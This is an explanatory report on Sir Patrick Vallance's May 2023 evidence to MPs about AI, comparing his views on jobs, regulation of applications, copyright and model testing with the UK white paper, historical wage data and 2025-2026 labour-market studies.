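# Patrick Vallance's 2023 evidence to MPs on AI regulation and jobs

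## What was the hearing, and what was the government's policy on AI at the time?

On 3 May 2023 Sir Patrick Vallance gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examined the work of the UK's science department. He had stepped down the month before as Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the official who advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science. The MPs wanted him to look back on his five years in the post, but they also asked him about artificial intelligence (AI). He told them that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as the industrial revolution's, and that he would regulate the application of AI rather than the advance of the technology. Five weeks earlier the government had published its plans for regulating AI in a white paper, a formal statement of proposed policy.

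### The witness and his former office

Vallance worked in medicine before he became Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2018. The Committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, summarised his career at the start of the hearing, which is transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Vallance had been professor of medicine at University College London and a hospital consultant, then head of drug discovery at the pharmaceutical company GlaxoSmithKline, and its president for research and development from 2012 to 2017. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Science Advice* reports that more than 14 new medicines won approval while he ran research there. His own research was on diseases of the blood vessels. Most of the public came to know him in 2020, when he stood beside the Prime Minister at the televised covid briefings.

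Vallance knew the policy side of AI, though he was not a specialist in the technology. From 2020 he also served as the government's National Technology Adviser, and in March 2023 he delivered a review to the Chancellor on regulating digital technologies.

The adviser can influence decisions but does not make them. No statute defines the role's scope, as the Institute for Government, a think tank, points out. The adviser reports to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the Prime Minister. The UK Government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials* requires the adviser to give the Prime Minister and Cabinet science advice whether or not they ask for it. Vallance told the MPs that the adviser need not be an expert in anything except scientific method, and should bring experts together and make sure that the uncertainties come out. When Stephen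 Metcalfe, another Conservative member, asked how ministers had responded to his advice on visas for scientists, Vallance replied that he had fed it in and that the decision was theirs.

By 3 May he no longer held even that position. He was speaking for himself, and in several of his answers on AI he used phrases such as "my own view" and "I may be wrong".

### A farewell session, separate from the AI inquiry

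Vallance gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 May 2023, in a session separate from its inquiry into the governance of AI. The Committee's listing, *Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023), calls the session a "Valedictory". The UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023), the catalogue entry for the hearing, lists it under its own piece of work, which lasted two weeks. The AI inquiry ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to Parliament's catalogue entry for its interim report, the Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

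Seven MPs asked Vallance 76 numbered questions, and the transcript's reference is HC 1324. Most of the session was about covid, the shortage of scientists in the civil service, research spending, the European Union's Horizon research programme, net zero and antibiotics. Eleven questions (46 to 53 and 58 to 60) were about AI. Katherine Fletcher, the Conservative MP who opened the subject, introduced it as a quick-fire round, and Vallance's answers were short and cited no research beyond his own review. They are the considered opinions of a well-placed generalist rather than a formal assessment.

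Fletcher did, however, connect the exchange to the inquiry by telling Vallance that the Committee was looking into AI and asking him which issues it should examine. He replied with his list of concerns.

Evidence to a Commons select committee carries very little weight on its own. A committee examines a department's spending, policies and administration. According to UK Parliament, it gathers written and oral evidence and then reports to the House. The government has promised to reply to every report within 60 days, although the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. A committee cannot make law, and ministers need not accept its recommendations. A witness's evidence therefore has an effect mainly when members take it up in a report, and even then only by persuasion.

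The MPs agreed their interim report on 19 July 2023 and published it on 31 August. Four of its paragraphs draw on Vallance's answers.

| Paragraph | What the Committee took from Vallance | Reference in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The comparison with the industrial revolution, which a Microsoft executive had already made to the inquiry | "Q47" only |
| 13 | Surprise at what large generative models could do | HC 1324, Q46 |
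| 75 | The possible scale of the impact on jobs | HC 1324, Q47 |
| 77 | The need to work out which jobs AI will affect and how to retrain people | HC 1324, Q51 |

The footnotes show that Vallance gave this evidence outside the inquiry. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cites the inquiry's own witnesses by question number alone, but three of its four footnotes to Vallance give the date and reference of a different session. The fourth, in paragraph 8, gives only the question number, 47, which looks like a slip. In the inquiry's own numbering, question 47 belongs to a January session with two Oxford researchers, so a reader of the printed report would look in the wrong place, although the footnote's link leads to the right transcript. Vallance is also missing from the report's list of 24 witnesses.

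The Committee quoted Vallance on the speed of progress and on employment. It did not quote him on truth, which he had called his most immediate worry, or on regulation, although it gave a whole chapter to the government's regulatory plans. His surprise seems to have had the clearest influence. The members concluded that the pace of development had surprised "even well-informed observers", which is close to his remark about people very near the field. However, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had told them much the same.

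### What he told the MPs about AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had just left Google and called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary", according to The Independent's *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution*. In the same week, on 4 May, the UK's competition regulator opened a review of AI models and the White House met leaders of four AI developers, according to the dates in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's footnotes.

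Fletcher began by asking Vallance whether the speed of AI's progress over the past five years had surprised him. Vallance replied that the large generative models had surprised everyone. He attributed this to very large datasets and very high computing power, which together had produced abilities that specialists had not been sure they would see, and had done so sooner and in a different way than expected. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code after learning from existing material. The best-known example at the time was ChatGPT, launched by OpenAI in November 2022. Policy documents from 2023 also refer throughout to foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models trained on a vast quantity of data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The Committee remarked in its interim report that people often use the two terms interchangeably. They overlap, but "generative"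 refers to what a model produces and "foundation" to how widely others can build on it.

Vallance started with two questions for the inquiry. He wanted the MPs to find out whether everything in AI was converging on one massive model, as some people thought, and what a country needs to probe and test the models he expected large companies to build.

He then named three areas of concern for society, which he said were not new. One was truth, and how people can recognise it when models can replicate all sorts of things. Another was jobs. The third was AI systems doing things that nobody foresaw, and the risks that follow. He thought this might be a longer-term matter. He noted that people disagreed about how far it could go, and suggested that the MPs examine the assumptions behind the disagreement.

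A few questions later, Tracey Crouch, a Conservative member, asked what Vallance would say to reassure a worried public if he were back in the press briefing room. He said the starting point was that AI was already improving medical imaging and would make everyday work easier, including in the legal profession. The Independent put this point at the top of its account of the hearing, giving it more prominence than it had in the room. Vallance began with open questions and risks when asked what to investigate and with benefits when asked to reassure people, so the order of his points reflects the questions more than his priorities.

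Vallance told Crouch that truth was the most immediate concern, and that one remedy might be to label AI output where appropriate so that nobody mistook it for something else. His other answers covered international coordination, calls for a pause in development, copyright, and whether the UK should try to build its own large model, which he doubted.

### The white paper of March 2023

Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented her department's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Its starting point was that existing law already covered a good deal of AI. For example, equality law applies to discriminatory algorithms, and data protection law applies to the personal data that a system processes. In the white paper, officials described these laws as a patchwork. Businesses had told them that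 the patchwork was uncertain and inconsistent, and that some risks fell into the gaps between regulators.

The department did not propose a new AI regulator to fill those gaps. It set out five principles and asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, to apply them within their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness, so that systems work as intended throughout their life and someone keeps assessing the risks;
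- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people know when and how an organisation is using AI and can understand its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk;
- fairness, so that systems do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort markets;
- accountability and governance, with clear lines of responsibility for supplying and using a system;
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

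Regulators were to look at what AI does in a particular setting, not at the technology itself. The department said that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used as part of a medical diagnosis. For the same reason, it declined to label whole sectors as high-risk, since even in critical infrastructure, AI that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk.

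None of this was backed by new law. The department argued that rigid requirements at this stage could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances. It expected to introduce, "when parliamentary time allows", a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would then have to show that it had taken account of each principle, but could still decide that its sector needed no action. The department would drop the idea if monitoring showed that the voluntary arrangement was working. Some regulators had already warned that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. Although the principles included redress, the department acknowledged that its initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress.

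To hold the arrangement together, the government would itself provide six support functions at first, and might hand them to an independent body later:

- monitoring and evaluating how well the framework worked;
- assessing risks across the economy;
- scanning for new developments and for gaps in coverage;
- supporting trials for innovators, including a regulatory sandbox (a supervised, time-limited trial in which firms test products under relaxed rules);
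- educating businesses and the public;
- keeping the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries.

Vallance had recommended a sandbox in his March review, but the department preferred to give firms tailored advice in the first pilot and left a safe test environment for later.

The department knew that foundation models fitted this design badly. A model that others can adapt to almost any purpose was unlikely to fall within a single regulator's remit, and a defect in it could quickly spread to every product built on it. The department still judged specific action premature. It left legal liability unchanged and promised close monitoring. It also raised the possibility of tracking the computing power used in training, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size.

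All three of Vallance's concerns appear in the document, but jobs get the least attention. The department listed AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk, and it assigned "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, to the central risk function. Donelan acknowledged in her foreword that some people feared AI would replace or displace jobs, but said she envisioned it complementing the way people work. None of the five principles deals with job losses.

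On 3 May the white paper was still a proposal, with consultation questions attached. It was the most important statement of government policy on the subject Vallance was discussing, but nobody names it in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. The closest anyone came to mentioning it was Crouch's question about the timetable for the sandbox, which she took from Vallance's review. No MP asked him whether the five principles were the right ones or whether regulators needed a legal duty to apply them. Any view of the white paper attributed to him from this hearing is therefore an inference from what he said about regulation in general.

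## Was the comparison with the industrial revolution sound?

Vallance's comparison is defensible as a warning about how large AI's effect on jobs might become, but the history he used to explain it is weaker. British output did not fall at the start of the industrial revolution, although wages lagged behind output for decades. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI has reduced openings for young people in some occupations, but so far it does not suggest job losses across the economy.

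### What he said and how the press reported it

In answer to question 47, Vallance told the MPs that there "will be a big impact on jobs" and that it "could be as big as the industrial revolution was", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript. He was sure of a big impact but offered the comparison only as a possibility. He then asked how "we" were going to think about it "over a slightly longer timeframe", but gave no number of years. He also did not say whether he was comparing the number of jobs lost, the speed of the change or the eventual rise in living standards.

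He returned to jobs in question 51, when Tracey Crouch asked him how he would reassure the public. He said that "we need to get ahead of that" by working out which jobs and sectors AI would affect most and how to retrain people. He saw two possible outcomes, one in which "lots of people do not have a job" and one in which "lots of people have a job that only humans can do". As an example of the better outcome, he said patients might get more time with their doctor. He did not say which outcome he thought was more likely.

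Some of the press made this sound more urgent. The News Dojo's *British tech chief warns AI's social impact* (2023), a blog's copy of a story with a Fox News headline, described him as "urging politicians to act immediately to prevent significant job loss". He did not say "immediately" about jobs, and he called the threat to truth the most immediate harm. The story also combined sentences from two answers that were four questions apart. The Independent stayed closer to his words, reporting that the government needed to think about retraining. The more urgent version has some basis, since getting ahead of a problem does mean starting early, but preparing for a longer-term change is different from taking emergency action against mass unemployment.

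### Output grew from the start, but wages lagged

Vallance told Crouch that the initial effect of the industrial revolution was "a decrease in economic output" as people moved into different jobs, followed by a benefit. He gave no source, and his claim conflicts with the standard estimates.

In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) used output estimates by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley to put the growth of British output per worker at 0.26% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.63% from 1800 to 1830 and 1.12% from 1830 to 1860. Growth was slow at first but positive in every period. Improved estimates published by Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors in 2015 give much the same result. Using them, Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found output per worker 15.9% higher in 1820 than in 1770. The population grew by about 1.13% a year over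 that period, so if the workforce kept pace, total output roughly doubled. Averages over decades can hide a bad year or two, but Vallance was describing a phase of the industrial revolution, not a brief recession.

Wages fit his account better. Allen compared output per worker with the real wage, which is the wage adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The table sets both at 100 in 1780 and applies these percentages in turn.

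| Year | Output per worker | Real wage | Wage as a percentage of output per worker (1780 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1840 | 146 | 112 | 77 |
| 1900 | 277 | 250 | 90 |

By 1840, wages had fallen 23% behind output per worker, and by 1900 they had closed more than half of that gap. Allen named the first phase "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital, so the rate of profit roughly doubled and owners took a larger share of national income. They invested much of this income, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output.

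Crafts disputes the size of the pause. He calculates that Allen's figure of 46% for growth in output per worker should have been 39% by Allen's own method, and the newer data give 38.4%. He points out that wages rose by 18%, not 12%, on Allen's own cost-of-living index. With those corrections, wages were about 15% behind output per worker in 1840. Other historians estimate that wages grew by 35% or 46.5% over the same period, which would remove most or all of the gap. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds the most optimistic series convincing.

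The two also disagree about whether workers' share of national income fell. That share is the wage divided by the price of what the economy produces, then divided by output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought instead, because no suitable index of output prices existed in 2009. This matters because British factories were exporting cotton goods at rapidly falling prices. Using output prices, Crafts found that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4%. Crafts concluded that the industrial revolution was not a case of machines sharply cutting labour's share.

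Population growth also complicates the link between machines and wages. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries, population growth like that of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25%. By that standard, a rise of 11.6% was quite a good result. The steam engine, the technology people most associate with the period, added little to productivity before 1830.

A "pain first" account is therefore reasonable for wages if pain means a long period of very slow growth. Average wages did not collapse, but they don't show that workers in some trades lost their livelihoods. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* draws its lesson for AI from the weavers, whose experience is closer to what worried people in 2023 than any national average.

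The productivity J-curve, a modern theory from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, comes close to what Vallance described. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it also has to redesign its work, train its staff and build new systems. This takes labour and money straight away, but the statistics mostly do not count what it creates as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or slows, then recovers and overshoots when the investment pays off. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites their paper and expects a similar period of adjustment with AI.

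The J-curve supports a narrower claim than the one Vallance made. It describes measured productivity, which can dip while the economy keeps growing, and part of the dip comes from how statisticians count investment. It is a plausible forecast for firms adopting AI, but it is not evidence that British output fell during the industrial revolution.

### Why either of his outcomes is possible

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine can take over. Egan (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses their framework to explain how AI could change employment:

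- displacement, when AI takes over tasks that people used to do and firms need fewer workers for the same output;
- productivity, when cheaper production leads firms to expand and to hire people for the tasks AI cannot do;
- reinstatement, when the technology creates new tasks for people, such as fitting AI tools into a firm's way of working.

Egan adds that jobs may move between industries even if the total stays the same, so some workers will have to retrain.

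Vallance's medical example shows how one technology can lead to either of his outcomes. Suppose ten doctors each work 40 hours a week, 24 with patients and 16 on paperwork, and AI takes over all the paperwork. Six doctors could then provide the same 240 hours of consultations, and four would lose their jobs. Or all ten could stay and provide 400 hours, which would give each patient two-thirds more time. The result depends on whether anyone will pay for the extra consultation time, which in the NHS is a budget decision.

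Across the economy, displacement is more likely to prevail if AI is just good enough to replace people but not good enough to make production much cheaper, because firms then have little reason to expand. Egan thinks the main risk is that productivity gains disappoint while new tasks appear too slowly, which could raise unemployment for a time. He cites forecasts of long-run UK job displacement that range from none to about eight million jobs, a range consistent with both of Vallance's outcomes.

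The UK government's *Assessment* reproduces International Monetary Fund estimates that about 35% of UK workers are in jobs where AI could do or assist many tasks but is more likely to help than to replace them, for example because mistakes would be serious. Another 32% are in jobs where AI is more likely to do the work itself. Officials caution that nobody has extensively tested the scores behind such estimates against what happens to jobs.

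### What UK data show so far

Most of the recent studies rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how much of their work AI could in theory do or assist with, and then compare changes in hiring. In the UK, hiring has generally fallen further in the more exposed occupations.

Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column?*, another post by a Bank of England staff member, compared online job adverts in 26 groups of occupations. Adverts fell by 15% in the third most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. These appear to be average yearly changes between 2023 and early 2026. Adverts fell most for customer service jobs (23%) and administrative jobs (22%). Schlicht found no such pattern across industries, which she attributes to each industry's mix of occupations. She thinks it is too early to attribute the falls to AI with confidence, because UK vacancies also fell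 after firms hired too many people in the pandemic, while employment costs rose and remote working made junior staff more expensive to train.

*Entry-level hiring in the UK*, a report by LinkedIn and the government's AI & the Future of Work Unit, gave a similarly mixed result using LinkedIn data. Total UK hiring in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier, and 30 of 38 entry-level occupations were declining. Hiring of junior accountants, graphic designers and software engineers had fallen by 27% to 29%, while sales and customer-facing roles were growing. Yet entry-level hiring as a whole had fallen roughly in line with the rest of the market, which is hard to explain by AI alone.

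Employment data look quite different from hiring data. British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* used official survey data up to March 2026 and found that the occupations most exposed to AI had added a few jobs, while the least exposed, such as bricklayers and street cleaners, had lost some. Hiring has slumped in manual work too, with manufacturing job adverts down 58% since June 2022, according to Fortune (2026). The employers' group CBI reports in *‘Low hire, low fire’ labour market dynamics persist* (2026) that total employment rose and unemployment fell in the quarter to June 2026, but youth unemployment stayed above 16%. Firms are keeping their staff and taking on few new people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job, whether or not AI is the reason.

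Surveys of employers give differing pictures of AI's effect on jobs. TechFinitive's *AI isn't helping NEETs find jobs* describes a survey by the Work Foundation, a research centre at Lancaster University, in which one in three UK employers had cut entry-level openings over the past year. Six in ten of the larger firms blamed AI and automation. In an official business survey that Egan cites, only 4% of the firms using AI had reduced their workforce because of it. The two surveys asked different questions, and a firm can stop recruiting without cutting its workforce. Employers' explanations are also weaker evidence than payroll data.

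The government's *Assessment* of January 2026, the most thorough official review, found the fall in hiring suggestive but did not accept it as proof that AI was the cause, for two reasons. Exposure scores measure what AI could do, not whether firms have adopted it. Exposed occupations are also concentrated in industries such as finance and information technology, which suffer more when interest rates rise. One UK study it cites, by Klein Teeselink of King's College London, found that job adverts fell further in more exposed occupations from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but returned to their original level after around 20 months. A Danish study using detailed records of individual workers found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours, even among people who used it every day.

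### Young workers in the US and France

The best-known evidence comes from the United States. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, whom the study sorted by age and by their occupation's exposure to AI.

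From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young people came from weaker hiring, since they did not leave or lose exposed jobs more often than before.

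The paper does not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so a weak market for graduates could produce the same pattern. The difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points. Allowing for education halved it to about 9. Allowing for interest rates and remote working as well reduced it to 8, which is too small to distinguish from chance in the paper's data. Employment growth in the two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic.

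However, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The paper also draws on data about how people use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly have Claude do a task for them. Where users mostly have it help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This suggests that both of Vallance's outcomes may be happening at once, to different people.

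Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen further in occupations more exposed to AI. Fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

### Why these data cannot settle the question of scale

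The effect so far is much smaller than that of the industrial revolution. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. Employment at all ages rose by about 6%. Comparing occupations also exaggerates the loss when people switch between them. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a shop instead, the gap between the occupations widens, but the number of people in work stays the same.

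A small effect after less than four years does not refute Vallance either. At the growth rate Allen gives for 1760 to 1800, output per worker rose by about 1% in four years, and nobody at the time could have known from that figure that an industrial revolution had begun. AI adoption is also at an early stage. According to the government's *Assessment*, only about one in five UK firms used AI or planned to, while the length of tasks AI agents could complete in fields such as coding was doubling about every seven months. Most of the hiring data therefore reflect weaker tools than firms can now buy. Ministers acknowledge the gap in knowledge. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), a written answer of 30 November, they said they were monitoring AI's effect on jobs and putting another £23 million into a research institute on the subject.

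Studies that compare more and less exposed occupations would also miss a change that affected all of them equally, and they are poor at counting new kinds of work. They are better at showing where the first effects appear. If Vallance's worse outcome were beginning, experienced workers in exposed occupations should start to fare worse, and more people should lose jobs they already hold. Up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found neither.

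## What did he want regulated, and did that match the white paper?

Vallance wanted to regulate how people use AI without restricting the work that makes it more capable. The department's white paper took the same approach and cited his advice in support. He put more emphasis than officials did on testing companies' models and on international agreement. His review had sided with AI developers on the use of copyrighted training data, but he did not make this clear to the MPs. The main weakness of his position is that rules on applications may not reach the company that builds the underlying model.

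### Applications, not advances

Katherine Fletcher asked whether AI needed an international conference like the UN's climate summits. Vallance agreed that AI was a global issue, then asked what anyone would want to regulate. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, he said "you would not regulate the advance of the technology" but "would think very carefully about the application". When Fletcher asked whether he meant regulating the outcomes, he said yes.

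A rule on the advance of the technology might cap the computing power a developer can use for training, or require a licence before training starts. A rule on an application might require a hospital to show that its scan-reading software is accurate enough for its patients. Outcomes differ slightly, because a regulator can check an application before anyone uses it but can only see the outcome afterwards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology combined the two in the white paper by promising to regulate according to the outcomes AI was likely to produce in a particular application.

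Vallance had already taken this view in *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023), a letter to the Chancellor dated 17 February, which recommended regulating "the application of a technology rather than the technology itself". He meant it as a general rule for digital technologies, life sciences and green industries, and qualified it with "where applicable". He left out the qualification when he spoke to the MPs. That November, his successor, Angela McLean, repeated the rule almost word for word, including the qualification, in *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (McLean, 2023), which advised on how regulators should support growth.

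His main reason was that early rules can harm a young technology. He thought regulators should concentrate on applications close to reaching the market, where rules could help firms introduce them safely. Duckett's *The importance of engineers and not strangling AI* reports his warning at a public event that an ill-informed backlash could hold back AI, as he said had happened with gene editing and nanotechnology. He also said there that good regulation supports innovation, and gave the example of the medicines regulator, which had changed how it worked with industry during the pandemic to help vaccines progress.

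### Who would pause?

Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether the people calling for a pause in AI development were wrong because China and other countries would carry on regardless. Vallance replied that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem very sensible to him.

The call for a pause came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. During the pause, developers and outside experts would agree on safety procedures, which independent experts would then audit. Other AI research could continue. The institute's newsletter listed Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple,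 among the signatories.

Stringer's question misdescribed this proposal. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause that included "all key actors", imposed by governments if the laboratories did not act quickly. Vallance gave a good reason for the UK not to stop alone, especially as the largest developers were foreign-owned, but he did not say whether a joint pause would be sensible. That depends largely on whether companies and governments could check that their rivals had stopped, which neither he nor Stringer discussed.

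### The review behind his answers

The government had asked Vallance to find ways of regulating new technologies that would encourage investment and growth. His report on digital technologies, Vallance's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), came out on 15 March, seven weeks before the hearing. In it he described four problems with the existing system:

- fragmentation: more than ten regulators deal directly with digital technologies, and their responsibilities overlap. A company planning a space mission, for example, needs licences from both the aviation and communications regulators, and possibly an export licence as well;
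- pacing: technology often develops faster than regulators can respond, although firms saw a greater risk in regulating too early;
- skills: regulators struggle to recruit and keep AI and data specialists, whom private firms also want;
- incentives: regulators have little to gain from approving something new. They told McLean that they were more likely to get the blame for harm than the credit for growth.

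In his February letter, Vallance had listed capacity as a fifth problem. Helping innovators takes staff and money, and the medicines regulator's quick work in the pandemic had left backlogs elsewhere.

He proposed regulating a technology in three stages. While the technology is new, the UK should be flexible and willing to differ from other countries, so it can set the standards in markets it wants to lead. As the technology grows, regulators should learn from supervised trials. Once the technology is established, the UK should seek common international rules so its firms can sell abroad.

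The review does not fit easily with his answer to Fletcher. It puts international agreement last, for the purpose of trade. At the hearing he wanted an international position on AI while the technology was still changing fast, because no country could protect itself alone. Both positions could be right if governments agreed on the dangers first and on detailed product rules later, but he did not explain how they fitted together.

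His first recommendation was a regulatory sandbox for AI, run by several regulators and open within six months. Firms would apply by a set deadline, and those accepted could run a supervised test on real customers without risking fines or liability. At the end, the regulators would jointly decide on any licence or rule and share what they had learned with the rest of the market.

Suppose a firm has an AI tool that diagnoses patients from their medical records. Normally it would deal with the medicines regulator about safety and the data protection regulator about privacy, and might get conflicting answers. In the sandbox, the two regulators would give it a single answer, and they would see how the tool worked before writing guidance for others. Vallance said the sandbox's design should take consumer protection into account, but did not say who would compensate a patient harmed during the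 trial.

When Tracey Crouch asked whether the government's timetable of six to 12 months was fast enough, Vallance said the sooner it got on with this, the better. He added that some regulators had already started an "embryonic sandbox" themselves.

The last recommendation in the review was to avoid regulating emerging digital technologies too early. Vallance presented this as a clear message from industry. The trade body techUK says the review was done quickly and in close contact with industry, and that it included several key requests from techUK's members. Firms know which rules slow them down, but they also benefit from lighter rules, and Vallance gave no example of an AI rule that had come too early. It is easier to defend the second half of the recommendation, which was for government and regulators to build up their knowledge rapidly so that they could shape the rules "at the right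 time".

### Training data, labels and copyright

Fletcher also asked whether AI needed rules on its inputs. Vallance said that over-regulating input "at the moment would probably just stifle innovation". He was more interested in watermarking, which he described as a way of knowing which data a model had taken in and where they came from, though he said the technology could not yet do this. Watermarking more often means putting a hidden signal in AI output so that people can distinguish it from human work, and the Future of Life Institute used the word in that sense.

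Vallance suggested labelling AI output where appropriate. In his review, he had gone further and recommended requiring altered images to be labelled as generated or assisted by AI. Labels help prevent honest confusion, but they only partly address his concern about truth because someone who sets out to deceive people can leave them off.

His answer on copyright left out more. Crouch asked whether the creative industries could agree on a code of practice for AI, or whether someone would have to intervene. Vallance replied that "we have argued for" what he called "absolute clarification on IP and copyright". The review does call for a clear policy, but he didn't mention that it also specifies what the policy should be.

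The dispute is about text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material, for example to train an AI model. UK law has allowed it for non-commercial research since 2014. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, the government had proposed allowing it for any purpose, but withdrew the plan in February 2023 after criticism from the creative industries. A month later, Vallance recommended that ministers work with the AI and creative industries to find ways to allow it "for any purpose", including for publicly available material under copyright. Rights holders would instead enforce their rights against AI output. He also recommended a code of practice, clearer guidance for AI firms on their legal responsibilities, and better tools for detecting infringement.

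Under Vallance's approach, a developer could lawfully train a music model on a singer's recordings without asking her, and she could act only if the model produced something too close to her songs. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, head of the industry body UK Music, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that anyone using someone else's work needs permission. Under that rule, the singer would have a claim as soon as the developer used her recordings.

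Vallance defended his approach to the MPs by comparing AI to people who hear music and are influenced by it when they write their own, without necessarily copying it. The difficulty was deciding what counts as the equivalent influence for AI and what counts as copying. The comparison supports judging a model by its output, but it does not address the objection to training, because a developer normally has to copy a recording to train a model on it, whereas a listener can be influenced by a song without copying it. His interest in tracing data does fit his approach, because a singer who claims a model copied her song has a better case if she can show that the developer used it in training.

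### A national ability to test models

Vallance told Fletcher that the UK needed a "core national capability" to probe and understand models built by large companies. Greg Clark, the chair, later returned to this, asking whether dependence on foreign-owned companies was a concern and whether the UK should consider a sovereign capability.

Vallance said the UK needed to be able to use, probe and work with AI models. He did not think a public project could build a better large language model than the big companies already had, and compared the idea to past attempts to invent a new internet. He said the London company DeepMind might manage it, but it was American-owned. When Fletcher asked whether the UK would be checking other people's models, he said yes, and that it should also work out their vulnerabilities and how to improve them. He accepted that witnesses who disagreed might be right.

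His argument is based on cost and the likelihood of success. It leaves the dependence that worried Clark in place, because a state that can test a foreign company's model still relies on that company to supply it.

### How his views compare with the white paper

The table compares Vallance's evidence and review with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's white paper.

| Subject | Vallance in early 2023 | White paper, March 2023 | Result |
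|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Applications, not the advance of the technology | The use of AI, not the technology itself | Agreement |
| Timing | Build knowledge first and avoid acting too early | No new law at first | Agreement |
| Inputs to training | Too much regulation would stifle innovation | Possible duty to report models over a certain size | Department more open to a rule |
| Labels | Where appropriate, and a requirement for altered images | Consultation on making organisations disclose their use of AI | Vallance went further |
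| Sandbox | Several regulators, with relaxed rules | Several regulators in one sector, starting with advice | Partial agreement |
| Testing models | A core national capability | Mainly firms and private assurance services | Vallance went further |
| International action | Necessary, since no country can protect itself alone | Compatible rules, through existing international bodies | Vallance went further |
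| Copyright | Allow data mining for any purpose | Outside the proposed framework | Vallance took a side |
| Legal duty on regulators | No stated view | Expected later, unless it proved unnecessary | Vallance silent |

The agreement on timing reflects the influence of Vallance's review. Officials cited its warning that rushed regulation could stifle innovation, and said their approach aligned with it. Sanchez-Graells's critical blog post, *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023), treats the review and the white paper as parts of the same "light-touch" policy. That is fair on the central question of what to regulate and when, but it overlooks their differences on testing and copyright.

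Vallance and the white paper differed in emphasis on testing. Vallance put the ability to test models near the top of his list for the MPs. The department planned to monitor risks centrally and mentioned a new Foundation Model Taskforce that would help build UK capability, but it expected firms to check their own systems or buy that service from a growing private market.

The department's approach also went beyond regulating use, despite its slogan. Its accountability principle covers organisations that research, design and train AI systems as well as those that deploy them. Regulators could also issue requirements for developers of large language models. Taken literally, Vallance's remark to Fletcher would leave less room for such rules.

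### The problem of the underlying model

A hospital supplier, a bank and a school software company might all build products on the same foundation model, which sometimes produces convincing but false information. The regulators for health, finance and education could each act against the product in their own field, but they may all lack the power to make the developer correct the model. The three companies probably could not correct it themselves.

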